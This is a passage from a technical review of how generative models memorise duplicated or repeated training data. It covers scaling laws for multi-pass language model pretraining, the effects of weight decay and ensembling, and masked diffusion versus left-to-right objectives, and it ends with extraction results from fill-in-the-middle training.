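With 1,000 copies, the model fits one example's noise closely, but this distorts only one direction out of 100. With 100 copies, it fits the noise of ten examples fairly closely, and the total damage is greater. The damage occurs because the copies outweigh the evidence from unique examples in the directions they share. The model has not run out of parameters, since 90 directions are unaffected. Language models are much more complex, but the example shows that the peak in damage does not depend on features specific to them.

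Diffusion models trained on unique strings from an artificial grammar provide more direct evidence of displacement. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, the share of valid strings fell temporarily when copying began, and it fell less in wider networks. The researchers suggest that, to store examples, the network reused parts that had represented general rules. They inferred this from the output and did not trace it inside the network.

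To test the idea in language models, researchers would need to measure how many bits of the repeated text each model stores and compare that number with the damage. Chudnovsky and colleagues report the damage only as held-out loss.

### Duplicated pictures

Image collections contain many duplicates too. In 2023, a team led by Nicholas Carlini prompted Stable Diffusion with the captions of 350,000 of its most duplicated training pictures. They generated 500 pictures per caption and found about a hundred near-copies of training pictures. The team found that duplicated pictures were easier to extract, but that duplication alone did not explain which pictures the model had memorised. Because the search concentrated on duplicates, it provides little evidence of how often the model copies pictures that occur only once.

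Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, explain how one network can copy duplicated pictures while still producing new ones. They study a denoiser with two layers:

f(x) = W₂ [W₁ᵀx]₊

The brackets set negative values to zero. Each column of W₁ is a pattern that the network compares with the noisy picture. When the pattern fits, the network adds the matching column of W₂ to the output.

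Zhang and colleagues proved that the training loss has a local minimum with two kinds of weight columns. For each duplicated picture, one column is a scaled copy of the picture. For groups of distinct pictures, the columns hold the main ways in which those pictures vary, which the network can combine into new pictures. When they trained the network on data with duplicates, the learned weights contained both kinds of columns.

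The theorem also gives the number of copies a role. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty of strength λ on large weights. The stored column can exist only if

(copies of the picture) / (size of the training set) > λ / ‖x‖²

where ‖x‖ is the length of the picture when written as a list of numbers. Suppose that the right-hand side is 0.001 and the training set has 10,000 pictures. A picture then needs more than ten copies for its column to survive. Without weight decay, the condition always holds, so a picture can have its own column even if it occurs once, as long as the network is large enough.

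The proof assumes a single noise level and well-separated groups of pictures. It shows that such a minimum exists, but not that training always reaches it. The theory also predicts that a stored picture strongly activates very few units, while a new picture moderately activates many. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 500 memorised and 500 new pictures from Stable Diffusion, and the spread of activations separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.987.

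### Typical examples and shared pieces

Even after exact copies are removed, some training examples are more likely to reappear than others. In May 2026, *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* reported experiments with 20,000 distinct strings from an artificial grammar like the one used by Favero and colleagues. The grammar used some rules much more often than others, so some strings consisted mostly of common pieces and others contained rare ones. At each checkpoint, the researchers generated 100,000 strings and recorded when each training string first appeared. On average, strings made mostly of common pieces appeared earliest.

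A string may occur only once, but its common pieces occur in many other strings, so every pass trains the model on them repeatedly. The researchers found signs of copying in these pieces before whole strings reappeared. A model that had only learned the rules would also produce some pieces from the training set by chance, so they corrected for this:

λ = (P − f) / (1 − f)

Here *P* is the share of generated pieces that occur in the training set, *f* is the share of all valid pieces that do, and λ is the estimated share that the model copied (not the weight decay above). If 40% of valid pieces occur in the training set but 55% of generated pieces do, λ is 0.25. The estimate can rise for reasons other than copying, such as a general preference for common pieces. The models developed such a preference just as copying began, producing the most common pieces too often and the rare ones too seldom.

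Models trained on 10,000 CelebA photographs also reproduced typical faces earlier. The researchers estimated how typical each face was from the collection's labels for 40 attributes, such as baldness or lipstick. In the grammar experiments, models also took longer to memorise training sets with more rare strings. These findings are about which examples a model copies first, and a model trained for long enough may copy the rare ones too.

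Language models show a similar pattern. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned models for one pass on a million sequences and recorded which ones the models could then complete word for word, excluding any they could already complete before fine-tuning. The share memorised ranged from 0.015% for general web text to 4.6% for company emails. On average, the memorised sequences were easier to compress, and the original model had assigned them higher probabilities.

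Borkar and colleagues compared memorised sequences with others that the original model found equally hard and learned equally fast. In most of these comparisons, the memorised sequences shared more eight-token phrases with the rest of the data. In one group of mathematical texts, memorised sequences had a median of about 4,700 matches, while the others had 35. But they removed duplicates only from the data used to study memorisation, not from the fine-tuning data, so some of the matches could come from full copies rather than shared phrases.

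To memorise an example, a generator has to store everything in it that its general knowledge does not predict, which is more for a rare example than for a typical one. Many researchers had expected models to memorise rare examples first, because once a model has learned the general patterns, rare examples account for most of the remaining loss and so have the strongest influence on further training. Studies of classifiers support this expectation, but a classifier only has to store a label for each unusual example.

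Whether a rare passage counts as more memorised than a typical one can also depend on the measure. Several studies of language models, including that of Morris and colleagues, found unusual text over-represented among memorised examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general model needs 100 bits to encode a typical passage and 300 to encode a rare one. After training, the typical passage needs 10 bits and the rare one 150. The model has stored 150 bits of the rare passage and 90 of the typical one, so the rare passage is more memorised when measured in bits. But the model will produce the typical passage about once in 1,000 attempts and the rare one practically never, so the typical passage is more memorised when measured by copying.

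## Language models trained several times over the whole corpus

Most duplicates in a web corpus are accidental, but developers also repeat data on purpose by training several times on a whole corpus or a chosen part of it. They have partly reversed the move to single-pass training, which Komatsuzaki recommended in 2019, because good text has become scarce. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold each year, while web text grows by 3%. The shortage is worse in specialised fields such as mathematics and in languages with little written material.

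Developers differ in how many passes they make over their training data. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developers of the open model OLMo 3 limited repetition to between four and seven passes, while those of Phi-4 reported gains from up to 12 passes over synthetic text. SmolLM2's developers saw progress level off after about ten passes over mathematical data. Nearly all the research on how many passes to make measures held-out loss and does not test for copying.

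### What a repeated token is worth

Researchers predict a language model's held-out loss with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many smaller training runs. The Chinchilla law, the usual starting point, assumes a single pass:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so for a fixed amount of computing a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. The best compromise is the N and D that minimise the formula for that amount of computing.

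When a model makes several passes over U unique tokens, the number of tokens it processes overstates the amount of data. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D with an effective number of tokens, using runs with up to nine billion parameters:

D_eff = U [1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

where R is the number of passes after the first and R* is a fitted constant of about 15.4. The first repetition is worth almost as much as new text, and each later one is worth less than the one before.

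| Passes over the corpus | Equivalent number of passes' worth of new text |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.73 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 |

Four passes over a dataset are worth 93% as much as one pass over four times as much data, and in the experiments the difference in loss was negligible. Four passes became a common rule of thumb for safe reuse. A revised version of *Will we run out of data?* (2022), which forecasts when developers will exhaust the stock of human text, draws on the same work. It estimates that repetition can stretch a dataset by a factor of at most 3 to 15, and uses 5 because reaching 15 would take an impractical number of passes.

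Muennighoff and colleagues applied a similar discount to the parameters of models that were too large for their unique data. Both discounts level off, so the formula never predicts that another pass will raise the loss. But when Kim and colleagues trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, held-out loss fell at first and then rose with further passes. They point out that Muennighoff and colleagues' 2023 fit left out most of the runs that had overfitted.

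### A penalty for repetition

In May 2026, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, proposed a different correction. They count every repeated token in full but add a separate penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the law is

L(N, U, R) = E + A/N^α + B/[U(1 + R)]^β + P·R·N/U

The penalty grows with the number of repetitions and with the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. P is a fitted constant, about 0.023 for ordinary web text and standard training settings.

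This ratio helps explain when the four-pass rule works. A model trained on 20 unique tokens per parameter has an N/U of 0.05, and its penalty for four passes is about 0.003. A model with two parameters per unique token has an N/U of 2 and a penalty of 0.14, which is large for a language model's loss.

Lovelace and colleagues fitted the law to models of 15 million to one billion parameters, trained for up to 16 passes. Among runs with more than one pass, the simple form explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. A fuller penalty raised this to 99%:

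penalty = P·R^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ

with P = 3.27 × 10⁻⁷, δ = 1.675, γ = 0.636 and κ = 1.345. Because δ is greater than 1, each extra pass does more damage than the one before.

Suppose that a developer has 250 million unique tokens and can afford about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations. Refitted to the same runs, the effective-data formula favours a model with 500 million parameters and seven passes. The law with the fuller penalty favours 700 million parameters and five passes. The table gives the predictions calculated from the fitted constants, along with the results when Lovelace and colleagues trained both models. (The terms may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

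| | 500 million parameters, 7 passes | 700 million parameters, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 1.75 billion | 1.25 billion |
| Loss predicted by the effective-data formula | 3.004 | 3.018 |
| Revised law: loss floor E | 1.838 | 1.838 |
| Revised law: cost of limited model size | 0.533 | 0.482 |
| Revised law: cost of limited data | 0.556 | 0.642 |
| Revised law: penalty for repetition | 0.219 | 0.174 |
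| Loss predicted by the revised law | 3.147 | 3.137 |
| Measured loss | 3.174 | 3.131 |

The larger model with fewer passes did better, as the revised law predicted. Two tests with 500 million unique tokens gave the same result. In one, a 2.2-billion-parameter model reached a perplexity of 17.7 after three passes, compared with 19.3 for a 950-million-parameter model after seven.

The choice between the two models in the table depends on the exact form of the penalty. With the simple form, the smaller model would have the lower predicted loss, 3.20 against 3.22. The fuller form also predicts a loss of 3.12 for the smaller model if it makes only five passes, which would beat both options with about 30% less computing. These differences are no larger than the formula's errors, but they suggest that using the whole compute budget may not be worthwhile. In a further experiment that supports this,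 Lovelace and colleagues doubled the budget for the same 250 million tokens. The law's predicted optimum was three billion parameters and two passes, but the resulting perplexity was 23.1, slightly worse than the 22.9 they had reached with half the computing.

Muennighoff and colleagues recommended smaller models and more passes in 2023, but Lovelace and colleagues later recommended the opposite. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants in the single-pass part of the 2023 formula, which came from another group's training runs. With those constants, the formula explained only 71% of the variation in the 2023 study's own single-pass runs. Refitting them raised this to 99%, and the corrected formula also favoured larger models and fewer passes.

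The revised law has precise constants but has had limited testing. All the runs used one learning rate, and the models were small by current standards. The models were also trained to predict the next token, and tolerance for repetition depends on the training objective.

### Larger datasets and more passes

According to the effective-data formula, four passes over a corpus are worth one pass over 3.73 times as much data, whether the corpus has a million tokens or a trillion. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* that the value of repetition also depends on corpus size. They define the effective reuse rate for K passes as how many times larger the dataset would have to be for one pass to do as well. If ten passes do as well as one pass over six times as much data, the rate is 6.

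They worked out this rate for linear regression with *d* features and noisy target values. With a constant learning rate η and *n* examples, the expected test error, beyond what the noise makes unavoidable, is approximately

c·e^(−2ληKn) + ησ²tr(H)/4 + σ²d/(2n)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, H is the matrix of average products of the features, λ is its smallest eigenvalue and c depends on the starting error. The first term is what the model has not yet learned, and it shrinks as the number of steps, Kn, grows. The second comes from the random jolt of training on one example at a time. Lowering the learning rate reduces it, but the model then needs more steps to learn. The third is the effect of the noise in this particular dataset, which more passes cannot remove.

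Extra passes help because they allow a lower learning rate. With the best learning rate, the first two terms together shrink roughly as log(Kn)/(Kn), while the third shrinks as 1/n, so the third becomes the largest when the number of passes, K, reaches about log n. Each pass is nearly as useful as new data when K is well below log n, but once K is well above it, the reuse rate stays near a limit proportional to log n.

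Yan and colleagues also analysed noise-free data in which a few features are common and most are rare, as words are in ordinary text. For such data, the reuse limit grows as a power of the dataset size *n*. In their simulation the exponent was about 0.28, so a dataset ten times larger had a limit about 1.9 times as high.

The logarithm in the first result depends on the learning rate being constant. If the learning rate falls during training, as it usually does in practice, one pass already comes within a constant factor of the best achievable error. The reuse rate then has an upper limit that does not grow with the dataset, although it might still approach that limit more slowly for larger datasets.

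To test the idea on text, Yan and colleagues trained a language model with 300 million parameters for 100 passes on sets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens, and compared the results with a single pass over 200 billion. They recorded how many passes it took for the reuse rate to fall to 75% of the number of passes. For one billion tokens this was about five. Larger datasets tolerated slightly more repetition, with a tenfold increase in data adding less than two passes. These runs also used a constant learning rate.

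In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (November 2026), Yang, Miao and Bordelon reported the opposite trend. They trained models with 85 million parameters on 10 to 100 million tokens, and the number of passes that gave the lowest held-out loss fell from about 14 to about 9 as the dataset grew.

The two results need not conflict, because another pass can help much less than new data long before it starts to do harm. However, the revised scaling law also predicts the point at which harm begins, and this prediction is inconsistent with the November result. For a model of fixed size making many passes, the law's constants imply that ten times as much data raises the best number of passes by about 60%. Yang, Miao and Bordelon used smaller datasets, a constant learning rate and no weight decay, and it is unclear which of these differences matters.

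The evidence on model size is more consistent. Yang, Miao and Bordelon found that, for models trained on 100 million tokens, the best stopping point fell from 21 passes over the data to 6 as model size grew from 11 million to 680 million parameters. This is in line with the penalty for a high ratio of parameters to data.

### Strong weight decay

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, makes it harder for a model to fit the peculiarities of individual examples. Developers usually set its strength to 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that this is far too weak for a large model trained on a small corpus. With standard weight decay and 200 million tokens of training data, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of passes and the learning rate for each.

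They then tuned weight decay as well. The best strength was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual value. Held-out loss now fell steadily with model size:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. The figure of 3.43 is the predicted loss of an infinitely large model. It is an extrapolation from only four sizes, although it varied by at most 0.02 when they repeated the runs with different random seeds. The tuned models made 8 or 16 passes, well beyond the four-pass rule.

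Lovelace and colleagues fitted the simple form of their law separately for each strength of weight decay, and the fits show both the benefit and the drawback of weight decay.

| Weight decay | Overfitting constant P | Loss floor E |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

Increasing weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cuts the penalty for each repetition by about 70%, but it also raises the loss that remains with unlimited data. In single-pass training, which has no repetition, the stronger setting was worse at every budget. With 250 million unique tokens, the law predicted that the stronger setting would become better above about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. At 10¹⁹ operations, it lowered perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3.

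The best strength depends on how scarce the data are. At 400 million unique tokens, a strength of 3.0 was never the best at any of the budgets studied. The type of web text mattered much less. When Lovelace and colleagues repeated the experiments on educational web pages, P changed by only 5%.

### Averaging several models

A developer with spare computing power can also train several models on the same corpus and average their predictions, a method called ensembling. Kim and colleagues trained models with different starting weights and data orders, then averaged their logits, the scores a model converts into probabilities. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single infinitely large model. The predicted loss for an ensemble of an unlimited number of these models was 3.34.

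The best settings for a member of a large ensemble differ from those for a model used alone. When Kim and colleagues trained the members with more passes and less weight decay, the predicted limit fell further, to 3.27. Each member overfits more, but overfitted models make different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them. One explanation proposed in earlier theoretical work is that text contains several useful clues to the same answer. A single model tends to rely on one of them, and separately trained models may rely on different ones.

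Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best loss they predict for ensembles with more and larger members. Running many models takes a lot of compute, so they also trained a single model with 300 million parameters to imitate an ensemble of eight. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

Ensembling also allows longer training. Yang, Miao and Bordelon explain this with models that combine random features linearly, much like the solvable diffusion network of Bonnaire and colleagues. If M such models train on the same data, the expected squared error of their average is

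C_shared + (C_single − C_shared)/M

Here C_single is the expected squared error of one model, and C_shared is the expected product of two different models' errors on the same input. C_shared reflects mistakes the models have in common, which averaging does not reduce. The remainder, C_single − C_shared, comes from disagreement between the models, and averaging M models divides it by M.

They analysed the case where each model has as many features as there are training examples and the labels contain no noise. Late in training, the error of a single model grows as the square root of the training time *t*, while the shared error stays bounded. In one regime, the shared error falls towards its limit as 1/√*t*. The part of the ensemble's error that changes with time is then approximately

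J/√t + H√t/M

with positive constants J and H. This is lowest at *t* = JM/H, so twice as many models should train for twice as long. In other regimes, which depend on how the useful information is spread over the features, the best time grows as M^(2/3) or stops growing.

In the language models, the best number of passes grew more slowly with the number of models averaged, M, at about M^0.27. Four models could therefore train for about 45% longer than one before their average got worse. Ensembles of four also had a loss 0.12 to 0.20 lower than single models with the same total number of parameters. The experiments agree with the theory's general mechanism but not with the faster growth it predicts in some regimes. The models were trained without weight decay, which probably left more disagreement for averaging to remove, but Kim and colleagues show that ensembling still helps when weight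 decay is carefully tuned.

### Timing repetition by what the model retains

Another approach is to control when the model meets an example again. In July 2026, Zuo and colleagues proposed a method called memorisation-guided data reuse, in which repetitions come only after a model has begun to forget the example. Their measure of retention is

gap(τ) = loss when the example first appears − loss after τ further tokens of training

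A large gap means the model still benefits from having trained on the example. The gap was approximated by comparing a saved model's loss on unseen text with its loss on text it had seen earlier in training.

For a model with 100 million parameters, the gap was largest about 0.15 billion tokens after an exposure and had mostly disappeared after 1 to 5 billion. The curve was nearly the same for checkpoints from 20 billion to 500 billion tokens into training. If a corpus has fewer tokens than the gap takes to fade, each example recurs while the model still retains much of it, and the model learns less from the repetition. Repeats are further apart in larger corpora, which may be one reason why these corpora can be repeated more times without harm.

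With a corpus of four billion tokens, held-out loss fell about as fast during repeated passes as it did on new data, although it remained higher. Zuo and colleagues call repetition under these conditions "mathematically equivalent" to fresh data in learning efficiency. Parallel loss curves from one small model do not establish that, but they suggest that an example can become useful again once the model has lost most of the information specific to that example.

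They then trained models on 0.8 billion tokens of mathematical text and added varying amounts of ordinary web text to lengthen the interval between repetitions. The table shows when accuracy on a mathematics test first peaked.

| Length of cycle, in tokens | Share of web text | Passes at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 billion | 6% | about 30 |
| 0.95 billion | 16% | about 125 |
| 1.6 billion | 50% | about 175 |

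A cycle of 3.2 billion tokens gave results similar to 1.6 billion. The peaks come far later than four passes. Spacing can't easily explain the jump from 30 to 125, because the cycle grew by only 12% while the share of web text more than doubled. Adding just 6% web text also greatly improved accuracy over mathematics alone, although it hardly changed the spacing. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture confounds their comparison. These results are therefore better evidence for mixing in varied text than for a particular interval.

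The experiments varied only the length of a fixed cycle. A scheduler that monitors each example during training and chooses which ones to repeat remains future work.

### Held-out loss and verbatim storage

Repetition can raise a model's loss on new text and enable the model to reproduce its training text. Both effects are often called "overfitting" or "memorisation", but the studies of whole-corpus repetition mainly measured loss on new text.

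| Study | Outcomes measured |
|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | held-out loss |
| Lovelace and colleagues | held-out loss and benchmark scores |
| Yan and colleagues | held-out loss |
| Yang, Miao and Bordelon | training and held-out loss |
| Kim and colleagues | held-out loss and benchmark scores |
| Zuo and colleagues | held-out loss, retained loss and test scores |
| *Memorization Without Overfitting* | exact memorisation and overfitting |

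Zuo and colleagues use the word "memorisation" but state that they mean retained learning, not the ability to reproduce text verbatim.

A model can memorise text before its held-out loss starts to rise, because that loss is an average that a few memorised passages barely affect. *Memorization Without Overfitting* found that larger models memorised a larger share of their data exactly before they overfitted. Models memorised nouns and numbers first, possibly because they help identify a particular example. Eichin and colleagues found signs in the Pythia models that most of the mechanisms for reproducing memorised text formed early in training, and that later training mainly refined them.

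By one estimate, the models of Kim and colleagues were large enough to store their whole training corpus. Their fitted law gives a held-out loss of about 3.6 nats, or 5.2 bits, per token for a model with 300 million parameters. At that rate, storing all 200 million training tokens would take about 1.04 billion bits. At the earlier estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, this model could hold 1.08 billion bits, just enough for the corpus, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model could hold about five times as much as it needs. The capacity estimate came from much longer training without such strong weight decay, so these models probably stored far less, though their good held-out loss does not show how much they stored.

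A rise in held-out loss does not show that a model can recite its training data, because a model can become too confident in patterns that occur in its corpus by chance without being able to reproduce any passage. Test error rises late in training even in the linear models of Yang, Miao and Bordelon, which do not generate text.

Methods that delay the rise may therefore have little effect on copying. Averaging cancels mistakes that differ between models, but if every member of an ensemble has stored the same passage, their average will also give it a high probability. The extra passes and weaker weight decay that suit large ensembles could increase what each member stores. Strong weight decay might reduce storage, but Eichin and colleagues found that in the largest Pythia models, the weight-decay part of each update was on average slightly aligned with memorisation. They did not test the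 much stronger settings used with repeated data, so a developer who chooses those settings to improve held-out loss would still have to test the model for copying.

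## Training objectives that show a different view at each repetition

Developers can also change the prediction task each time a model trains on the same text, whereas weight decay, ensembling and spacing leave the task the same. Changing the task is a form of data augmentation, like cropping or flipping a photograph each time an image classifier trains on it.

A left-to-right language model trained on the sentence "The old ferry leaves the island at noon every Sunday" predicts each word from the words before it, such as "ferry" from "The old" and "leaves" from "The old ferry". If each word is one token, the sentence gives ten predictions, and they are the same on every pass.

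A masked diffusion language model is trained to predict a random set of hidden words from the visible words on both sides. On one pass it might predict "ferry" and "noon" from the other eight words, and on the next "island" from "leaves" and "Sunday" alone. There are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 ways to hide at least one of the ten words. Any of the ten can be the target, with any selection of the other nine visible, so there are 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 different predictions.

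Some views recur more than others. The usual method picks a share *r* at random between 0 and 1 and hides each word with probability *r*, which makes every number of hidden words from 0 to 10 equally likely. The view with all ten words hidden therefore comes up about once in 11 passes, but a particular set of five only about once in 2,800. Many views also differ very little. The loss is

loss = −E[ (1/r) Σ log p(hidden word | visible words) ]

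where the sum runs over the hidden words and E averages over *r* and the choice of words. The factor 1/*r* makes up for the smaller number of predictions when few words are hidden.

Fill-in-the-middle training changes less. It cuts a text at two random places and moves the middle piece to the end, so that a left-to-right model predicts the middle after reading what comes before and after it. The cuts can differ each time the text is repeated. Developers use this method to teach models to fill gaps in code.

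### Masked and left-to-right models on limited data

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 masked and 100 left-to-right models on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens of web text. They trained the models, which had 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters, for up to 800 passes over the data. The table gives the results for 100 million tokens.

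| | Left-to-right | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss, single pass at the recommended model size | 7.07 | 10.65 |
| Best held-out loss | 3.71 | 3.55 |
| Passes at the best loss | 50 | 500 |
| Operations used to train the best model | 4.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |

The best masked model used about 29 times as much compute as the best left-to-right model. More compute would not have helped the left-to-right models, because their loss rose with further passes over the data. The masked models showed no sign of overfitting.

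When Prabhudesai and colleagues fitted the effective-data formula to both families, the reuse constant R* was about 500 for masked models and 31 for left-to-right ones. They also estimated how much computing a masked model needs to draw level, given U unique tokens:

C ≈ 192 × U^2.174

This gives about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations for 100 million tokens. With ten times as much data, the figure is about 150 times higher, so a developer with plenty of text has little reason to switch.

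Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, used larger datasets. They trained one-billion-parameter models on 96 billion tokens in total, of which between 0.5 and 96 billion were unique. The masked model overtook the left-to-right model on benchmarks with up to about 1.5 billion unique tokens, but with more than that it did not catch up before the run ended. A masked model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as a left-to-right model trained on 1.5 billion, so the researchers claim that masked models get three times as much out of their data.

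On one billion unique tokens, the crossover came earlier for larger models, up to eight billion parameters, because the larger left-to-right models overfitted more. It came slightly later with higher-quality text.

In their largest test, Ni and colleagues trained two models with 1.7 billion parameters for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens, mostly Python code. The masked model overtook the other early on some coding tests and only near the end on others. Each run took about 1.5 × 10²² operations, less than 2% of the compute that the formula above gives for 10 billion tokens. That formula describes held-out loss on web text and comes from runs with at most 100 million unique tokens, so it poorly predicts when a masked model will do better on a practical task.

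### The extra computing

The extra computation comes mostly from the number of passes. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a small matched comparison, found that masked training took only 4.7% longer than left-to-right training for the same number of steps. But a masked model learns less from each step, because on average it predicts only half of the words. Ni and colleagues estimate that masked models need more than 100 times as much training computation to reach their full potential.

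Masked models also need more compute than autoregressive models when data are plentiful, by a factor of 16 in a widely quoted estimate. Wang, He and colleagues traced part of this gap to the scoring in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (October 2026). The masked loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, and it averages over random orders of filling in the words, whereas in practice the model fills in the words it is most confident about first. Scoring the same models by that order cut the factor from 17.8 to 12.8.

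Most recent large diffusion language models write text in blocks from left to right and use masking only within a block. Wang and colleagues combined this approach with a more efficient network design and reduced the factor to 7.8 for blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 for blocks of four. But smaller blocks also provide fewer views. In a block of four, the model always has all the earlier text, and only the other three words can be visible or hidden, so each word has eight possible contexts instead of the 512 in the ten-word sentence. Wang and colleagues compared models at equal compute and did not examine repeated data, so it is unclear how much of the advantage on scarce data would remain in models that use blocks.

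### Was the comparison fair?

Both 2025 studies used settings developed for left-to-right models, which both teams regarded as a handicap for the masked models. But one of those settings was a weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues had found far too weak for left-to-right models trained on repeated data.

In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on 100 million unique tokens. They trained both kinds of model with strong weight decay, 0.8 for the smallest size and 1.6 for the two larger sizes. The table shows held-out loss.

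| Model | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right, weight decay 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Masked, weight decay 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Left-to-right, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Masked, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

The masked models had lower losses than the left-to-right models at every size with standard weight decay, but the left-to-right models had slightly lower losses when weight decay was strong. They also needed only 16 or 32 passes, whereas the masked recipe allowed 500 to 800.

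The masked losses in the last two rows are upper bounds, so those rows do not show that left-to-right models are better. On Wang and colleagues' fitted curves, exact scoring lowers a masked model's loss by about 0.05. A similar correction here would reverse the order at 664 million parameters but not at 140 million. The tuning was also uneven, because Xu and colleagues searched for the best learning rate, weight decay and number of passes for the left-to-right models, then gave the masked models the same weight decay and left their other settings unchanged. The safest reading is that most of the gap reported in 2025 came from weak weight decay in the left-to-right models.

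### Can a left-to-right model get the same gain?

If the benefit comes from varied views of the text, hiding some of a left-to-right model's input should help too. The model still predicts every next word, but with parts of the earlier text missing. Three groups tried this, and each got a different result.

Prabhudesai and colleagues found that neither hiding input tokens nor using dropout in the attention layers improved held-out loss. Ni and colleagues found that hiding 10% of the input helped, as did dropout, but neither closed the gap. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) closed it in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*. They trained 600-million-parameter models for 120 passes over three billion unique tokens and measured each model's average accuracy on six tests.

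| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 46.83% |
| Left-to-right with masked input | 47.98% |
| Masked diffusion | 48.08% |
| Left-to-right, weight decay 0.5 | 49.95% |
| Left-to-right, 10% dropout in the feed-forward layers | 51.30% |

Masking the input gave the left-to-right model nearly all of the masked model's advantage, and ordinary dropout gave it more. However, Gao and colleagues did not report giving the masked model stronger weight decay or dropout, which might have improved it as well.

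Differences in method probably explain some of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues drew a new masking rate for every sequence, as masked diffusion does, while the other two groups tested fixed rates. Gao's group also found that attention dropout, which Prabhudesai and colleagues used, stopped held-out loss from rising but hardly improved test scores.

Prabhudesai and colleagues had more success by varying word order. They trained a left-to-right model on up to 16 different orderings of each text, and with all 16 its loss came close to the masked model's. This is good evidence that varied views help a weakly regularised model, but it doesn't show that they help more than strong weight decay would.

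To test whether such objectives help beyond strong weight decay, Xu and colleagues added a second loss, with weight 0.4, to the ordinary left-to-right loss. They computed it on a copy of the text with up to half of its words hidden. Adding it lowered held-out loss at every model size, by about 0.006 at 72 million parameters and 0.03 at 1.4 billion. The team estimates that this improvement is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique data, much less than the threefold gain that Ni and colleagues reported against a weaker baseline.

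Their explanation comes from a simplified model in which each training text has two parts, one that helps predict the next word in any text and one that only identifies this text. An ordinary left-to-right model can lower its training loss by relying on the identifying part. If that part is sometimes missing, the model has to learn more from the part that carries over to new text.

A developer can also train one network on both objectives. Samuel and Charpentier (2025), in *Dual-objective Language Models*, trained 50 models with 470 million parameters on 32 billion tokens each, repeating the data between 1 and 128 times. They scaled benchmark scores so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100. With 128 repetitions, the purely left-to-right model scored 9.4 and the best mixture scored 19.1. With a single pass, the scores were 26.1 and 26.9. The best mixture at 128 repetitions used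 the left-to-right objective for 16 passes' worth of training and masking for the other 112. The models used a weight decay of 0.1, so stronger regularisation might have narrowed the gap.

### Book excerpts with new cuts in every copy

All these comparisons measured held-out loss or test scores. Von Arx and Dieudonné measured copying in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (May 2026). They trained two models with three billion parameters on about 103 billion tokens each. About 5% of the tokens came from book excerpts of 4,096 tokens, in 12 groups of 2,810 excerpts that occurred between 1 and 128 times. One model trained only from left to right. The other also trained to fill in the middle, with every copy of an excerpt cut at new points and half of the ordinary web pages cut as well. The two models did about equally well on general tests, so differences in copying are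 unlikely to reflect differences in ability.

The researchers gave each model 100 tokens from an excerpt and calculated its probability of producing the next 32 exactly. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 81% per token. Of roughly 337,000 passages, 3,279 were extractable from the left-to-right model and 2,230 from the fill-in-the-middle model.

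Those totals don't show that the difference reversed as the number of copies increased. Fill-in-the-middle training made fewer passages extractable than left-to-right training when there were few copies, but more at 128 copies. Its extraction rate grew roughly in proportion to the number of copies, while the left-to-right rate grew more and more slowly.

For longer passages, fill-in-the-middle needed more copies to overtake left-to-right training. At 128 copies, it gave moderate probabilities to more passages, while left-to-right training gave very high probabilities to more passages. Longer passages need a higher probability per token to reach a fixed threshold. If a model gives each token a probability of 80%, it will produce 20 tokens in a row about 1.2% of the time, well above the threshold, but 50 tokens only about 0.0014% of the time.

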